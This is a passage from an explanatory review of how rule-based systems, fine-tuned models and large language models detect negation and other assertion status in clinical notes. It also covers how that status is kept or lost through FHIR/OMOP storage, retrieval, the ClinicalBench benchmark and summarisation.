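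The translated list missed few common Swedish cues, which explains why recall held up. Some of the loss in precision came from two ambiguous Swedish words. "Icke" means "non-" or "not", and in all seven cases where it triggered a negation, it was part of a disease name, such as "icke allergisk astma" (non-allergic asthma). "Utan" can mean either "without" or "but". Dropping "icke" and adding a rule for "utan" raised precision to 77.9%.

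The rest probably has more to do with the type of text. In an assessment, doctors reason about what might be wrong with the patient, and a fifth of NegEx's wrong negations were in uncertain phrases such as "not certain". The definition of negation also lowered NegEx's score, because Skeppstedt's annotators labelled past conditions as negated. These made up 27% of the negations it missed, and NegEx was unlikely to find them because it has no cues for the past. A French version of ConText did somewhat better on negation; *SIFR annotator* reports an F1 of 0.84 to 0.86.

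### How far annotators agree

A program's score depends on the labels it has to match, and people do not always agree on them.

| Study | Who labelled the text | Agreement on negation | Agreement on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman and colleagues, ten report types | Pairs of physicians | Differed on 12 of 400 sentences | – |
| Skeppstedt, Swedish assessments | Physicians and a person without medical training | Kappa 0.75 | – |
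| South, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Developing a manually annotated clinical document corpus to identify phenotypic information* | Two clinicians | Kappa 0.67 | Kappa 0.67 |
| *The BioScope corpus*, radiology reports | Two linguists | F1 0.91 for cues, 0.76 for exact scopes | – |
| *The BioScope corpus*, biology articles | Two linguists | F1 0.79 for cues, 0.71 for exact scopes | – |

Annotators agree well when they only have to decide whether a clearly worded condition is absent, but less when they must also distinguish absence from doubt. In the Swedish sentences with a cue, 72% of the disagreements involved the label "ambiguous". Two people read 95 sentences without a cue and did not disagree on any of them. Annotators of the Dutch records also agreed much less on whether a condition was in the past than on whether it was negated.

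South and colleagues worked with 316 notes from patients with inflammatory bowel disease at a US veterans' hospital. Their lower figure for negation covers a choice among three labels (found, negated and hypothetical). Many of the notes were also forms with checkboxes, where a blank item could mean that the doctor had skipped it or that the answer was no. The two clinicians agreed perfectly about whose condition it was, but only one mention concerned someone other than the patient. They agreed barely more than chance would predict on whether a problem was acute or chronic (kappa 0.06).

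BioScope's annotators agreed on most cues but often disagreed on where the scope began or ended. This is another reason to be careful with scope scores, although such a disagreement affects a patient's record only if a condition is mentioned between the two proposed boundaries.

Skeppstedt's data also shows directly how much the choice of annotator matters. When she scored the same Swedish program on the same sentences, but against the labels of the person without medical training, precision fell from 75.2% to 69.0% and recall rose from 81.9% to 89.9%.

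### Language or labelling rules

If labels vary this much, some of the loss between collections must come from the labelling rather than from how doctors write. In their 2013 manuscript, Wu and colleagues partly blamed the guidelines, especially the rules about what to mark. They thought the different treatment of words like "afebrile" was too small to explain the gap. A program that missed all 299 such terms in i2b2 and got everything else right would score 0.957, a loss of only about 0.04, whereas classifiers trained on other collections scored 0.11 to 0.13 below the one trained on i2b2.

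The treatment of body parts could matter more. In MiPACQ's test set, 32 of the 158 negated mentions are body parts, while none of the 585 body parts in SHARP's test set is negated. (The published table swaps the two collections' headings, as the totals show.) The texts differ too, but it seems likely that one group of annotators marked the bowel as negated in a phrase like "no small bowel obstruction" and the other did not, so a program cannot match both sets of annotations.

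The cleanest way to measure the effect of guidelines is to label the same sentences under different rules. Wu and colleagues had no clinical notes labeled this way, but *Linguistic scope-based and biological event-based speculation and negation annotations* (Vincze, Szarvas and colleagues, 2011) made a similar comparison in biology. It used 8,942 sentences from research abstracts that appear both in BioScope and in Genia Event, a collection that labels biological events such as the activation of a gene. In these sentences, 1,554 events were negated in both collections. Another 1,484 lay within a negation scope in BioScope but were not negated in Genia, and 569 were negated only in Genia. A system that perfectly reproduced one set of labels would therefore score badly against the other. The effect is surely smaller between clinical collections, because they all label individual mentions, whereas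 a BioScope scope can include several events that Genia's annotators judged one by one.

Evidence also suggests that differences in guidelines don't fully explain the lower scores. Seed and Stratified both come from the SHARP project, whose annotators presumably followed the same or very similar rules. But when Miller and colleagues trained a classifier on Stratified and tested it on Seed, it scored 0.66, compared with 0.88 for one trained on Seed itself. A classifier trained on MiPACQ did better on Seed than the one trained on Stratified, scoring 0.73. Differences in the notes themselves are the most likely cause.

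So negation detection is solved, at most, for fairly uniform notes with labelled examples to learn from, and the MiPACQ results show that even labelled examples are sometimes not enough. Nobody has measured how much of the drop in scores on other notes comes from differences in language and how much from differences in annotation guidelines. A hospital can address both by labelling a sample of its own notes, because the sample contains its doctors' phrasing and the labels follow its own definition of absence. It can also use the sample to test an AI agent before the agent works on those records.

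## How large language models read negation and other status

A general large language model has no cue list, no scope rule and usually no training on assertion labels. It has learned how people use words from a large body of text, so it can interpret "afebrile" as "no fever". It can also use any part of the record that fits in its input. In line 3 of the invented note, it can connect "Takes furosemide" with "History of CHF", which ConText cannot do. It can also link a pronoun to "Mother" when only an earlier sentence mentions her.

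The drawback is that there may be no record of how the model read the text. When NegEx wrongly marks a term as absent, a developer can look up the cue that caused the error. A language model that summarises a note or orders a drug goes straight from the text to the summary or the order, so if it took the mother's facial swelling for the patient's, no label would show the mistake.

Developers can ask a model to label negation explicitly. Weng and colleagues instructed their models to delete the negated statements from each radiology report and to list the type of negation, the trigger words, a justification and a confidence score for each deletion. A radiologist can check this list against the report, although the justification may not reflect what led the model to its answer. Nearly all the clinical scores below come from tests that asked for an explicit answer about each condition, and an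 agent that never gives one could do better or worse.

### Class-by-class scores on the i2b2 notes

In March 2025, Kocaman and colleagues published the most detailed comparison. All seven authors work for John Snow Labs, which sells the models that scored best. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and BioBERT, a BERT-type model, on the i2b2 training notes. They didn't fine-tune GPT-4o, but gave it a prompt with a one-line definition of each status and one worked example. The table gives F1 scores on the i2b2 test notes, with MITRE's 2010 entry added for comparison.

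| System | Present | Absent | Possible | Hypothetical | Conditional | Someone else's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.976 | 0.975 | 0.759 | 0.911 | – | 0.943 |
| BioBERT, fine-tuned | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.787 | 0.918 | 0.590 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.937 | 0.891 | 0.692 | 0.677 | – | 0.805 |
| Amazon Comprehend Medical | 0.882 | 0.788 | 0.659 | 0.617 | – | 0.737 |
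| Azure AI Text Analytics | – | 0.761 | 0.583 | 0.763 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| NegEx | – | 0.897 | – | – | – | – |
| MITRE, 2010 (larger test set) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.87 |

Training on the i2b2 labels mattered more than model size. BioBERT has about one seventieth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored 0.957 overall, compared with Llama's 0.962. It also processed 100 mentions in 4 seconds, while Llama took almost 5 minutes.

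GPT-4o did worse than MITRE's 2010 system on every status they share except "possible". This may be partly because GPT-4o read altered text. The i2b2 licence forbids sending the notes to a cloud service, so Kocaman and colleagues first replaced the identifying details and the medical terms. NegEx's slight lead over GPT-4o on absent conditions means little, because the researchers scored NegEx only on the 1,978 of 2,594 absent mentions that matched a term it had found. They also scored the Amazon and Azure services only on conditions those services had found.

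GPT-4o scored lowest on hypothetical conditions, but the labelling rules may explain this as much as any misreading. The prompt described a hypothetical condition only as part of a hypothetical scenario. It did not mention the i2b2 convention of labelling pain as hypothetical when it is treated with as-needed painkillers, and someone given only the prompt would probably label that pain present. MITRE's results for medication sections showed that such cases are common.

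The two language models have dashes instead of scores under "conditional", the status on which the 2010 systems did worst. Merging conditional with hypothetical does not fully explain the dashes, because the language models have 12,444 test mentions and BioBERT has 12,592, and the difference of 148 is exactly the number of conditional mentions. The researchers therefore seem to have left those mentions out, which would mean that neither language model has a score for symptoms that occur only on exertion or after taking a drug. BioBERT scored 0.590 on conditional mentions, a clear improvement on 2010 but still its lowest score.

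The old rare-class pattern has therefore weakened but not disappeared. Fine-tuned Llama scored 0.943 on conditions belonging to someone else, although the test set contains only 131 of them. A prompted model doesn't depend on how many examples of a status the i2b2 training notes contain, but even a low error rate on other mentions can considerably reduce its precision on a rare status. If GPT-4o found 95% of those 131 mentions, for example, its F1 of 0.805 would imply that it also gave this status to about 54 of the other mentions, or fewer than one in 200.

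The comparison is a poor test of whether reading a whole note helps. Kocaman and colleagues found that Llama was less accurate when given the entire document than when given two sentences on either side of the mention. They also found that 95% of the relevant context words in the i2b2 notes lie within nine words before the condition and fifteen after it, so connecting distant sentences would seldom improve a model's score on those notes.

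### Newer models on clinical text

The 2026 scores are higher, but they cover fewer statuses. The table shows how Weng and colleagues' three language models scored when they labelled the test reports directly, using written rules and ten examples. The last row shows one of the small BERT-type models trained on human labels.

| Model | F1 | Recall, ordinary negation | Recall, shorthand such as "(–) metastasis" |
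|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.957 | 0.974 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.950 | 0.949 | 0.937 |
| Bio_ClinicalBERT, human labels | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.968 |

GPT-5.3 Chat missed about 5 of the 169 shorthand negations and Gemma about 31. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.3 Chat, because a radiologist refined the instructions by testing them on that model. Averaged over the larger training sets, the small models trained on human labels scored 0.009 higher than GPT-5.3 Chat, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The gap can be much wider when the language model has seen no examples. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* reports that a fine-tuned BERT-type model clearly outperformed a Mistral language model given no examples on German emergency medicine text, and that the Mistral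 model did especially badly on negation.

Possible conditions remain difficult to classify. *ClinicalBench*, published in May 2026, includes a check of its own assertion classifier on a small sample of hospital notes. The classifier scored 0.970 for absent conditions but 0.667 for possible ones. It found every possible condition, but half of its "possible" labels were wrong. In 11 of its 20 errors, it labeled a condition "possible" near words such as "likely" or "concerning for" when physicians judged the condition present.

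*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026) reported much lower scores. The study gave 46 models 380 whole admission and discharge notes and asked whether each patient had each of 29 conditions. Llama 3.3 70B had the best F1, at 72.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 72.2% and GPT-4o 70.7%. All of these models were old by late 2026, so the results are less current than the publication date suggests.

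The task also involved more than assertion status, because a model had to find the condition in a long note and sometimes infer it from a drug or a laboratory result. Scores varied greatly by condition. The GPT and Claude models agreed with the human labels on all 12 patients with HIV and had an F1 of about 93% for hypertension, but only about 77% for drug abuse.

Some of the apparent errors may reflect different readings of the question, because the prompt did not tell the models whether to count past conditions. If a model answered "no" for a cancer removed years earlier and the human reader had marked "yes", that answer counts as a missed cancer. A medical student labelled one hospital's notes and a junior radiologist labelled the other's. Each note had only one reader, so Mukherjee and colleagues could not measure how much people would have agreed.

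Neither Weng and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues report separate scores for conditions that are hypothetical, conditional or a relative's. GPT-4o's results from March 2025 therefore appear to be the latest class-by-class scores for a prompted general model, though they omit one class.

### General tests of negation

Outside medicine, researchers have built tests in which a single "not" changes the right answer. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (Seo, Moon and Lim, 2025) starts from statements that earlier tests had labelled either true or hallucinated, where "hallucinated" means contradicting the facts or the source text. GPT-4o added one "not" to each statement to flip its correct label, and 1,950 pairs remained after automatic and manual checks. Four small open models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-4B) then judged both versions.

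Negation made nearly all the results worse. On question answering, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 76.5% to 55.3%, barely better than guessing. The models also tended to label negated statements as hallucinated whether or not they were. In one part of the test, 600 of the 1,200 negated statements were true, and Mistral-7B classified only 39 of those correctly. Showing the models more examples or asking them to reason step by step did not consistently help. A small model with this bias would be a poor choice for checking medical summaries, which are full of correct negative statements. Seo and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test larger models, so their results are weak evidence about the models that hospitals would now buy.

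In October 2026, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) included two more recent commercial models among its eight. Each model was asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the first answer was correct, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated question in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40%. Rates across all eight models ranged from 37% to 71%, and Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, had the lowest.

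These failure rates are far higher than any on clinical negation, and differences between the tasks could explain the gap. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a listener might take one for a slip of the tongue. The model also has to produce another city, whereas a reader of "denies chest pain" only has to recognise that the patient has none. Still, the results show that a capable model can overlook a plain "not". Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident of it.

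### What happens inside the model

Two 2026 studies traced how small open models process negation. One of them, *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), gave six models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and checked whether they preferred a correct next word to an incorrect one. The models were right 45% to 58% of the time, compared with 92% to 97% when the prompt contained no negation. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation moved the model's preference towards the correct word, though often not by enough to change the answer.

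A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a component called attention moves information between words. In Llama 3.1 8B, Zhou and colleagues found the following sequence:

1. In the early layers, attention carries information about "not" to the word it negates. By the fourth layer, a simple classifier can tell from that position, almost without error, whether the prompt contains the negation.
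2. Around layer 14, attention passes a combined meaning to the end of the prompt, where the model will choose the next word. For "not gas" this favours "solid", and for "not in Asia" it favours "America".
3. The same layers also suppress words related to the negated concept, but less strongly.
4. Around layer 17, other attention components promote words that usually accompany the concept, as "frog" accompanies "amphibian", and these can override the earlier steps.

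Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy on negated prompts to between 64% and 69% across the six models. This is good evidence that the later layers were suppressing an ability the models already had.

Yoon and colleagues studied four open models and give a somewhat different account. They found that negation mainly weakens the retrieval of the original answer, while other components promote a stock alternative of the same kind, such as Paris for a capital city. The model fails when retrieval isn't weakened enough, or when the stock alternative happens to be the answer it should avoid. Zhou and colleagues put more weight on the model building a new meaning for "not gas". The studies used different prompts, which may explain the disagreement. In both accounts, the model detects the negation, but a strong association can then outweigh it.

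If the same competition occurs in medical notes, a denied condition should be most at risk of being misread as present when the rest of the note suggests it. "No history of CHF" would be harder to read correctly in a note about a breathless patient who takes furosemide than in one about a healthy patient. Neither group tested clinical text or single-word negations such as "afebrile", and neither could examine the internal workings of the commercial models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) notes that newer models in general do better on negation tests but remain opaque internally.

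Training can reduce this weakness. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make a larger correction when it was more confident of the original answer. On question types absent from the training data, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 47% to 85%, with almost no loss on general tests.

### Whether better models make the older work obsolete

Someone who needs a negation detector today can do without much of the older machinery. GPT-5.3 Chat came close to the best trained classifiers without a cue list, grammar rules or a large set of labelled reports. Long lists of symptoms, misspelt cues and phrases such as "no further bleeding" and "no treatment for hypertension" are all language problems, which these models keep getting better at handling. None of the tests described here used the strongest models of late 2026, which probably make fewer such errors. Small fine-tuned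 models still cost less.

Other errors arise because the note does not contain the answer. "Patient does not know if she has a fever" doesn't establish whether she has one, and a blank checkbox is just as unclear. A better model may be more likely to notice that the information is missing, but it cannot get it from the text. If its instructions allow only "present" or "absent", it has to guess.

A third group of errors comes from disagreement over what a label means, and a model cannot work out which definition a hospital wants just by reading the text well. Weng and colleagues counted a finding as negated even if the scan could not assess it, for example because the patient had moved. That suits their purpose, since an alert should not go off for a blood clot that nobody suspects. The same label would be dangerous for an agent deciding whether a patient needs treatment for a clot, because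 a blurred scan is not evidence that the clot is absent.

Such disagreements limit scores on phrases like "concerning for", which the annotators in van Aken and colleagues' study labelled inconsistently. Even a model that understood every sentence perfectly would lose points on mentions with this phrase. It was also among the triggers for most of the classifier's errors in ClinicalBench.

Clear definitions help both people and models. With written guidelines and a narrow task, Weng and colleagues' two annotators reached a kappa of 0.957. Kocaman and colleagues improved their fine-tuned Llama by describing each status in the prompt and renaming "present" as "confirmed". Examples can also convey a local convention. In *BRIDGE*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 95 language models on 87 tasks with real clinical text, though most of the tasks were not about assertion status. Giving the models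 five worked examples improved 91 of them, while asking them to reason step by step improved only 11.

The older research is therefore still useful for writing those instructions and choosing test cases. Its error lists show which sentences to include in the tests, and the disagreements between its annotators show which definitions a hospital has to settle first. None of these studies sorts a current model's mistakes into misread sentences, unclear notes and differing definitions. Physicians would have to check each mistake against the note and the labelling rules. Until they do, nobody can tell from an F1 of 0.97 how much of the remaining 0.03 a better model could remove.

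## How assertion status is lost between the note and the answer

A language model can read every sentence correctly and still get a condition's status wrong if the status was left out of its prompt. Instead of reading the notes, many agents rely on other programs to pick out the conditions, convert them to codes and store them. A search then selects what goes into the model's prompt. Alex Stinard, an emergency physician, built *ClinicalBench* to test whether answers improve when each condition keeps its status through all these steps.

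### The path of one negated mention

The table follows line 2 of the invented note, "Denies chest pain", and shows what each step might pass on.

| Step | With the status | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction: find the condition | chest pain, absent | chest pain |
| Coding: replace the words with a standard code | code for chest pain, marked absent | code for chest pain |
| Storage: write a database record | record with a status field | ordinary diagnosis, or no record |
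| Retrieval: select what bears on the question | "Denies chest pain" | "chest pain", cut off from "Denies" |
| Prompt: write out the facts for the model | "Absent: chest pain" | "Conditions: chest pain" |

Once a step drops a finding's assertion status, later steps can't restore it without going back to the note. Suppose a patient denies chest pain. If the software drops only the status, the model's input will list chest pain as a symptom the patient has. If it drops the whole entry, the input won't show whether the patient denied chest pain or was never asked about it.

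Stinard's own software made such errors. It recorded a fever as a finding when the discharge instructions only told the patient to call if one developed. It marked the swelling in "edema, likely due to noncompliance" as uncertain, although the doctor was unsure only of the cause. For eight test questions, seven of them about cancers, it correctly kept the heading "Family History" with the disease but wrote a reference answer in which the patient had it. An earlier version also failed to carry forward who had each condition. Fixing this raised the score on 30 family history questions from 63% to 73%, a gain of three correct answers.

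### Where FHIR and OMOP keep the status

FHIR stores a diagnosis in a record called a Condition, which has a verificationStatus field. HL7's current codes for this field include confirmed, unconfirmed, provisional, differential (one of several candidate diagnoses) and refuted. An older HL7 release defines "refuted" as ruled out by diagnostic and clinical evidence, which is stronger than line 2 of the invented note, where the patient only reports no chest pain. None of these codes marks a diagnosis as hypothetical, conditional or someone else's, and a relative's illness belongs in a separate type of record.

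*ClinicalBench* states that only Condition records have a verification status. HL7's *Understanding FHIR Modifier Extensions* lists the field for allergy records too.

Software that reads notes may instead mark negation in a modifier extension, an added field that changes the meaning of the record it belongs to. In one of HL7's examples, a program turns "No evidence of pneumonia" into a Condition record with the code for pneumonia, and only the modifier extension shows that the patient doesn't have it. Under FHIR, software may ignore an ordinary extension it doesn't recognise, but it must not process a record with an unrecognised modifier extension. It can reject the record, display the accompanying text without extracting data from it, or ask a person to review the record. According to HL7, developers often overlook modifier extensions.

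Hospitals that take part in research often copy their records into OMOP, a database format maintained by the research network OHDSI. OMOP's main table of conditions is for diseases the patient has. Under OHDSI's specification, family history, past diagnoses and codes that doctors enter while still ruling out a disease go in another table, called OBSERVATION. HL7 also tells developers to keep negated conditions out of the main table, and to consider recording them as observations if the absence matters.

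Leaving a negated condition out of the record still implies that the patient did not have it. Under the OHDSI specification, the lack of a record during a patient's observation period means that the event did not happen, even if nobody asked about it.

OMOP can store more detail. InterHop's diagram of the format shows a table for terms extracted from notes, with fields called term_exists, term_temporal and term_modifiers. A program that queries only the table of conditions will not retrieve them. OHDSI's *How to store family history in the OBSERVATION table* describes two ways to record family history, which can also make it hard to find. One puts a general code for family history in one field and the disease in another, so a program that reads only the disease field misses that the disease was a relative's.

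Converting FHIR records to OMOP can make a refuted diagnosis look like a real one. HL7's *StructureMap*, a set of machine-readable conversion rules for Condition records, copies the disease code, the dates and the field showing whether the disease is active or resolved. It has no rule for verificationStatus or for modifier extensions. If a developer ran these rules alone on a record of refuted pneumonia, they would get an ordinary pneumonia record. HL7's written guidance warns of this error, and a developer who follows it will filter out such records before converting the rest. In the draft of version 2, HL7 added a check that the record has a date but still no rule for verificationStatus.

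Plans also need to be filtered out. HL7's *Common Challenges When Transforming FHIR to OMOP* tells developers to leave out planned and unfinished procedures and medications, because OMOP should contain only what took place. An agent using a correctly built OMOP database would therefore not find the potassium planned in line 7 of the invented note listed among the patient's medications.

### Why a search for chest pain returns its denial

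An agent that works from the notes themselves usually can't read all of them, so a program splits them into passages and ranks these by how similar they are to the question. An embedding model turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers, q and p, and the search compares them by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the lists.

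The simplest lists count words. For the query "chest pain", the phrases "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" each contain both query words and one other, so both score 2/(√2 × √3), or 0.82. Embedding models handle synonyms better and can match the query to "pressure behind the breastbone". But they represent a passage largely by its topic, and a complaint of chest pain has the same topic as a denial of it. In a passage of several hundred words, "denies" has little effect on the numbers.

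Users often need to find the denial, since it answers the question "Does the patient have chest pain?" Retrieving denials does harm if the software treats a match as evidence of the condition, or if several old denials push a recent complaint out of the results. Splitting notes into passages can also separate "Denies" from the end of a long list, or the diseases in a family history from their heading, which the MITRE system relied on. *ClinicalBench* used passages of 256 or 512 tokens (words or parts of words) with an overlap of 64.

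ClinicalBench compared searching notes by word matching with searching them using an embedding model, Contriever. On its 110 negation questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 71.8% correctly with word matching and 76.4% with Contriever, so embeddings did no worse. With all the notes in the prompt, it answered 85.5% correctly, which suggests that both searches missed some relevant passages. This evidence is indirect because the scores depend on both the search and Claude's reading of the results.

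### Results with and without status labels

ClinicalBench has 400 questions about 43 patients in MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Stinard's system, EpiKG, uses 122 cue patterns to give each condition one of seven statuses and label it past, current or future. It stores the results in a knowledge graph, a network that links patients to their conditions and drugs. The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 scored with different information in its prompt.

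| What Claude received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 21.8% |
| Passages found by word matching | 52.0% |
| Passages found by embeddings | 50.8% |
| Passages and graph, no status labels | 50.0% |
| Passages and graph, with status labels | 46.2% |
| The same, with retrieval matched to the type of question | 60.2% |
| The same, if the system always knows the type | 68.5% |
| All notes | 59.2% |

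The 21.8% makes the later gains look larger than they are. Without the chart, Claude often replied, sensibly, that it didn't have enough information, but the scorer counted this as wrong. An earlier version of the scorer often gave credit for such replies and scored the same answers at about 50%.

Adding the status labels lowered the score by 3.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. This average combines large gains and large losses. In the table below, "matched retrieval" means that the system always had the correct question type.

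| Type of question | Number | Graph, no labels | Graph, labels | Labels and matched retrieval | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | 66.4% | 89.1% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Family history | 30 | 43.3% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Order of events | 40 | 55.0% | 10.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Past conditions | 50 | 42.0% | 12.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Current state | 50 | 54.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 18.0% |

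The labels improved Claude's answers about negation but worsened its answers about time. Stinard's explanation is that the labels distracted Claude. When asked which event came first, Claude listed assertion statuses instead. When a note mentioned a "history of depression", Claude concluded that the depression was over.

EpiKG addresses this by choosing what to retrieve based on the type of question. For a question about the present, it keeps only conditions labelled current. For a question about the past, it retrieves conditions labelled past, adds any that appear in an earlier admission but not in the latest one, and labels these additions "resolved". That rule treats a missing mention as a recovery, so it could label a lifelong disease "resolved" just because the latest notes don't mention it.

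Stinard credits this matching with the rise from 46.2% to 60.2%, but the detailed results don't fully support that. Questions about the order of events use the same default retrieval with or without the matching, yet their score rose from 10% to 55%. The keyword classifier for question types recognised none of the questions about past conditions, yet their score rose from 12% to 60%. EpiKG's prompt templates changed at the same step and may explain much of the improvement.

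The realistic version of EpiKG also did hardly better than a prompt containing all the notes, answering 241 questions correctly against 237. Without the 50 current-state questions, it did worse, scoring 59% against 65%. The evidence for the labels therefore comes largely from the current-state questions, on which the prompt with all the notes scored 18% and the labelled system with ideal matching scored 70%.

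### How reliable the scores are

The scorer checks answers for keywords. For questions about current state, it counts any answer with the word "current", "active" or "present" as correct. "Not found in current records" therefore passes even if the right answer is that the disease is active. For family history, uncertain and conditional questions, the scorer doesn't use the reference answer at all. One version of EpiKG without a language model returned "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" for almost every question. It scored 99.1% on negation because that reply contains the word "No". Stinard reports the score as an artifact.

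This weakness casts doubt on the gap between 18% and 70%. EpiKG's answers often repeat the type of question, as in "Current state: ...", so they contain a keyword whatever else they include. The labels may well help too, since Stinard judged 10 of 15 such answers fully correct, but no physician rated Claude's answers from the full notes. When Claude received EpiKG's labelled facts together with all the notes, it scored only 24% on current-state questions. The notes may have made the labels less effective, or changed Claude's wording so that the keywords no longer appeared.

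The scorer agreed with Stinard's judgment on 54% of 240 answers. It was too strict on 97 and too lenient on 13. Many of these disagreements came from the reference answers, which EpiKG's own software had helped generate. Stinard found 56% of the reference answers defective. The status classifier was the largest cause, accounting for 28 of 78 faulty questions. It often misread "history of CHF" as resolved heart failure.

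The worst references were for 30 questions about what had changed between admissions. EpiKG scored 96.7% on these questions with ideal matching, but Stinard judged none of the 15 answers in the audit fully correct. Without these questions, EpiKG's lead over using all the notes shrinks from 9.3 to 6.8 points.

The paper discloses that Stinard designed the benchmark, built the system, rated its answers and founded Sulci.ai, a company exploring the use of technology based on EpiKG. To reduce the conflict of interest, two other physicians rated answers to 50 questions without knowing which system had produced them. Both judged 12 of the answers produced without the chart fully correct, compared with 23 of EpiKG's, a gain of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 32). The gain was 30 points in the senior physician's ratings and 2 points in the resident's.

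The physicians compared EpiKG only with Claude answering without the chart, so they confirmed only that having the record helps. The evidence that status labels add anything to ordinary retrieval comes only from the keyword scorer. On that measure, the realistic version of EpiKG scored about 9 points higher than embedding search on 362 questions, after Stinard had removed the questions about changes and the eight about a relative's disease.

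### The claimed 84.3% ceiling

*ClinicalBench* also argues that a system without status labels cannot be right about status more than 84.3% of the time. The argument runs as follows:

1. Without labels, a system has to give every mention of a condition the same status.
2. It will choose "present", the most common one.
3. It will then be wrong about every mention with another status, so its accuracy is 1 minus the share of those mentions.

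In EpiKG's graph, 618 of 3,943 links to conditions and other facts had a status other than present. That is 15.7%, which leaves 84.3%.

However, the formula applies to individual mentions, which the graph merges. Of the 12,379 mentions, 1,428 were not present, which would put the ceiling at 88.5%. The ceiling also depends on the notes. In the 2010 i2b2 test notes, 70% of mentions were present, so the same formula gives a ceiling of 70%.

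Step 2 doesn't always hold either. In the Pittsburgh reports described earlier, 98% of mentions of a collapsed lung were marked absent. A system that always guessed "absent" for collapsed lung would be right 98% of the time by those labels, but under the formula it could be right only 2% of the time.

The most serious problem is with step 1, which holds only for a system that receives the names of conditions without the surrounding text. A model that reads "Denies chest pain" doesn't need a label to determine that the pain is absent. With all the notes and no labels, Claude answered 85.5% of the negation questions correctly. That measures something different from the accuracy in the formula, but it shows that a model can determine the status from the text. The 84.3% is better understood as an estimate of how accurate EpiKG's records would be if software stripped the status from them and treated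 them all as present, which would make about one record in six wrong.

### Agents that misread structured records

Even if the database keeps the status, an agent has to look in the right field. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill with 2,931 questions from clinicians, each about one MIMIC-IV patient whose record was in FHIR format. The average record was about 3 million tokens long, so the agents had to search it.

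The best agent, which used OpenAI's o4-mini and could search repeatedly and write code to analyse what it found, answered 50% of the questions correctly. Without code, the same agent found slightly more of the records it needed (71%, compared with 68%) but answered only 20% correctly, so interpreting the records was a large part of the difficulty. The other three models scored between 44% and 47% with the same tools. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones would probably do better.

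In some of the errors, an agent reported a failed search as a fact about the patient. One question was how often a doctor had prescribed the stomach drug famotidine during a patient's last hospital stay. The agent retrieved the prescriptions but looked for the drug's name in the wrong field. In these records, the name was in a separate record that each prescription pointed to. The agent answered zero, but the right answer was one. Another agent searched the procedures for measurements of a patient's ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening). FHIR stored them as observations, so this agent also answered zero, but there were 68.

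These wrong zeros look just like correct ones. The record really contained no matching data for about 24% of the questions, and the best agent answered 74% of those correctly.

The best agent also answered every question that depended on Condition records, although the percentages suggest there were only about 35. None of the errors Lee and colleagues describe involves verificationStatus, so their results don't show whether an agent would notice that a diagnosis on a patient's list is marked as refuted.

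## Summarising a record without changing what it says

An agent that finds the right passages and reads them correctly can still change a finding's assertion status when it summarises them. A summary has to leave words out, and dropping a short cue such as "possible" or "mother" is enough to change what a sentence means. The table shows how this could happen with the invented note.

| The note | A faulty summary | Change |
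|---|---|---|
| "Denies chest pain" | "Presents with cough and chest pain" | Absent to present |
| "possible early pneumonia" | "X-ray shows pneumonia" | Possible to present |
| "Rash with penicillin at age 6" | "Presents with cough and rash" | Historical to present |
| "Mother had facial swelling on lisinopril" | "Facial swelling on lisinopril" | Someone else's to the patient's |
| "If it falls below 3.5, give potassium chloride" | "Given potassium chloride" | Plan to completed treatment |
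| "Return if fever develops" | "No fever" | Hypothetical to absent |
| "Denies chest pain" | No mention of chest pain | Absent to unmentioned |

Suppose a note tells a patient to return if fever develops but gives no temperature. An agent that summarises this as "no fever" is guessing. The guess is reasonable, since a doctor would be unlikely to say this to a patient who already had a fever, but a later reader would assume that someone had taken the patient's temperature.

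Researchers use "hallucination" for a statement that the source contradicts or does not support, and "omission" for a fact missing from the summary. The last row of the table is an omission and the others are hallucinations.

### Why an omission is hard to notice

A doctor who doubts the summary line "Facial swelling on lisinopril" can search the note for lisinopril and see that it was the patient's mother who had the reaction. If the summary leaves out chest pain, the doctor has nothing to search for. To find out whether the patient denied it, the doctor would have to reread the record, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

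Language models that check other models' notes have the same difficulty. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of consultation notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. They asked models to score both notes and measured how reliably the flawed one scored lower, with 0.5 being chance. Across eight checker setups, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact.

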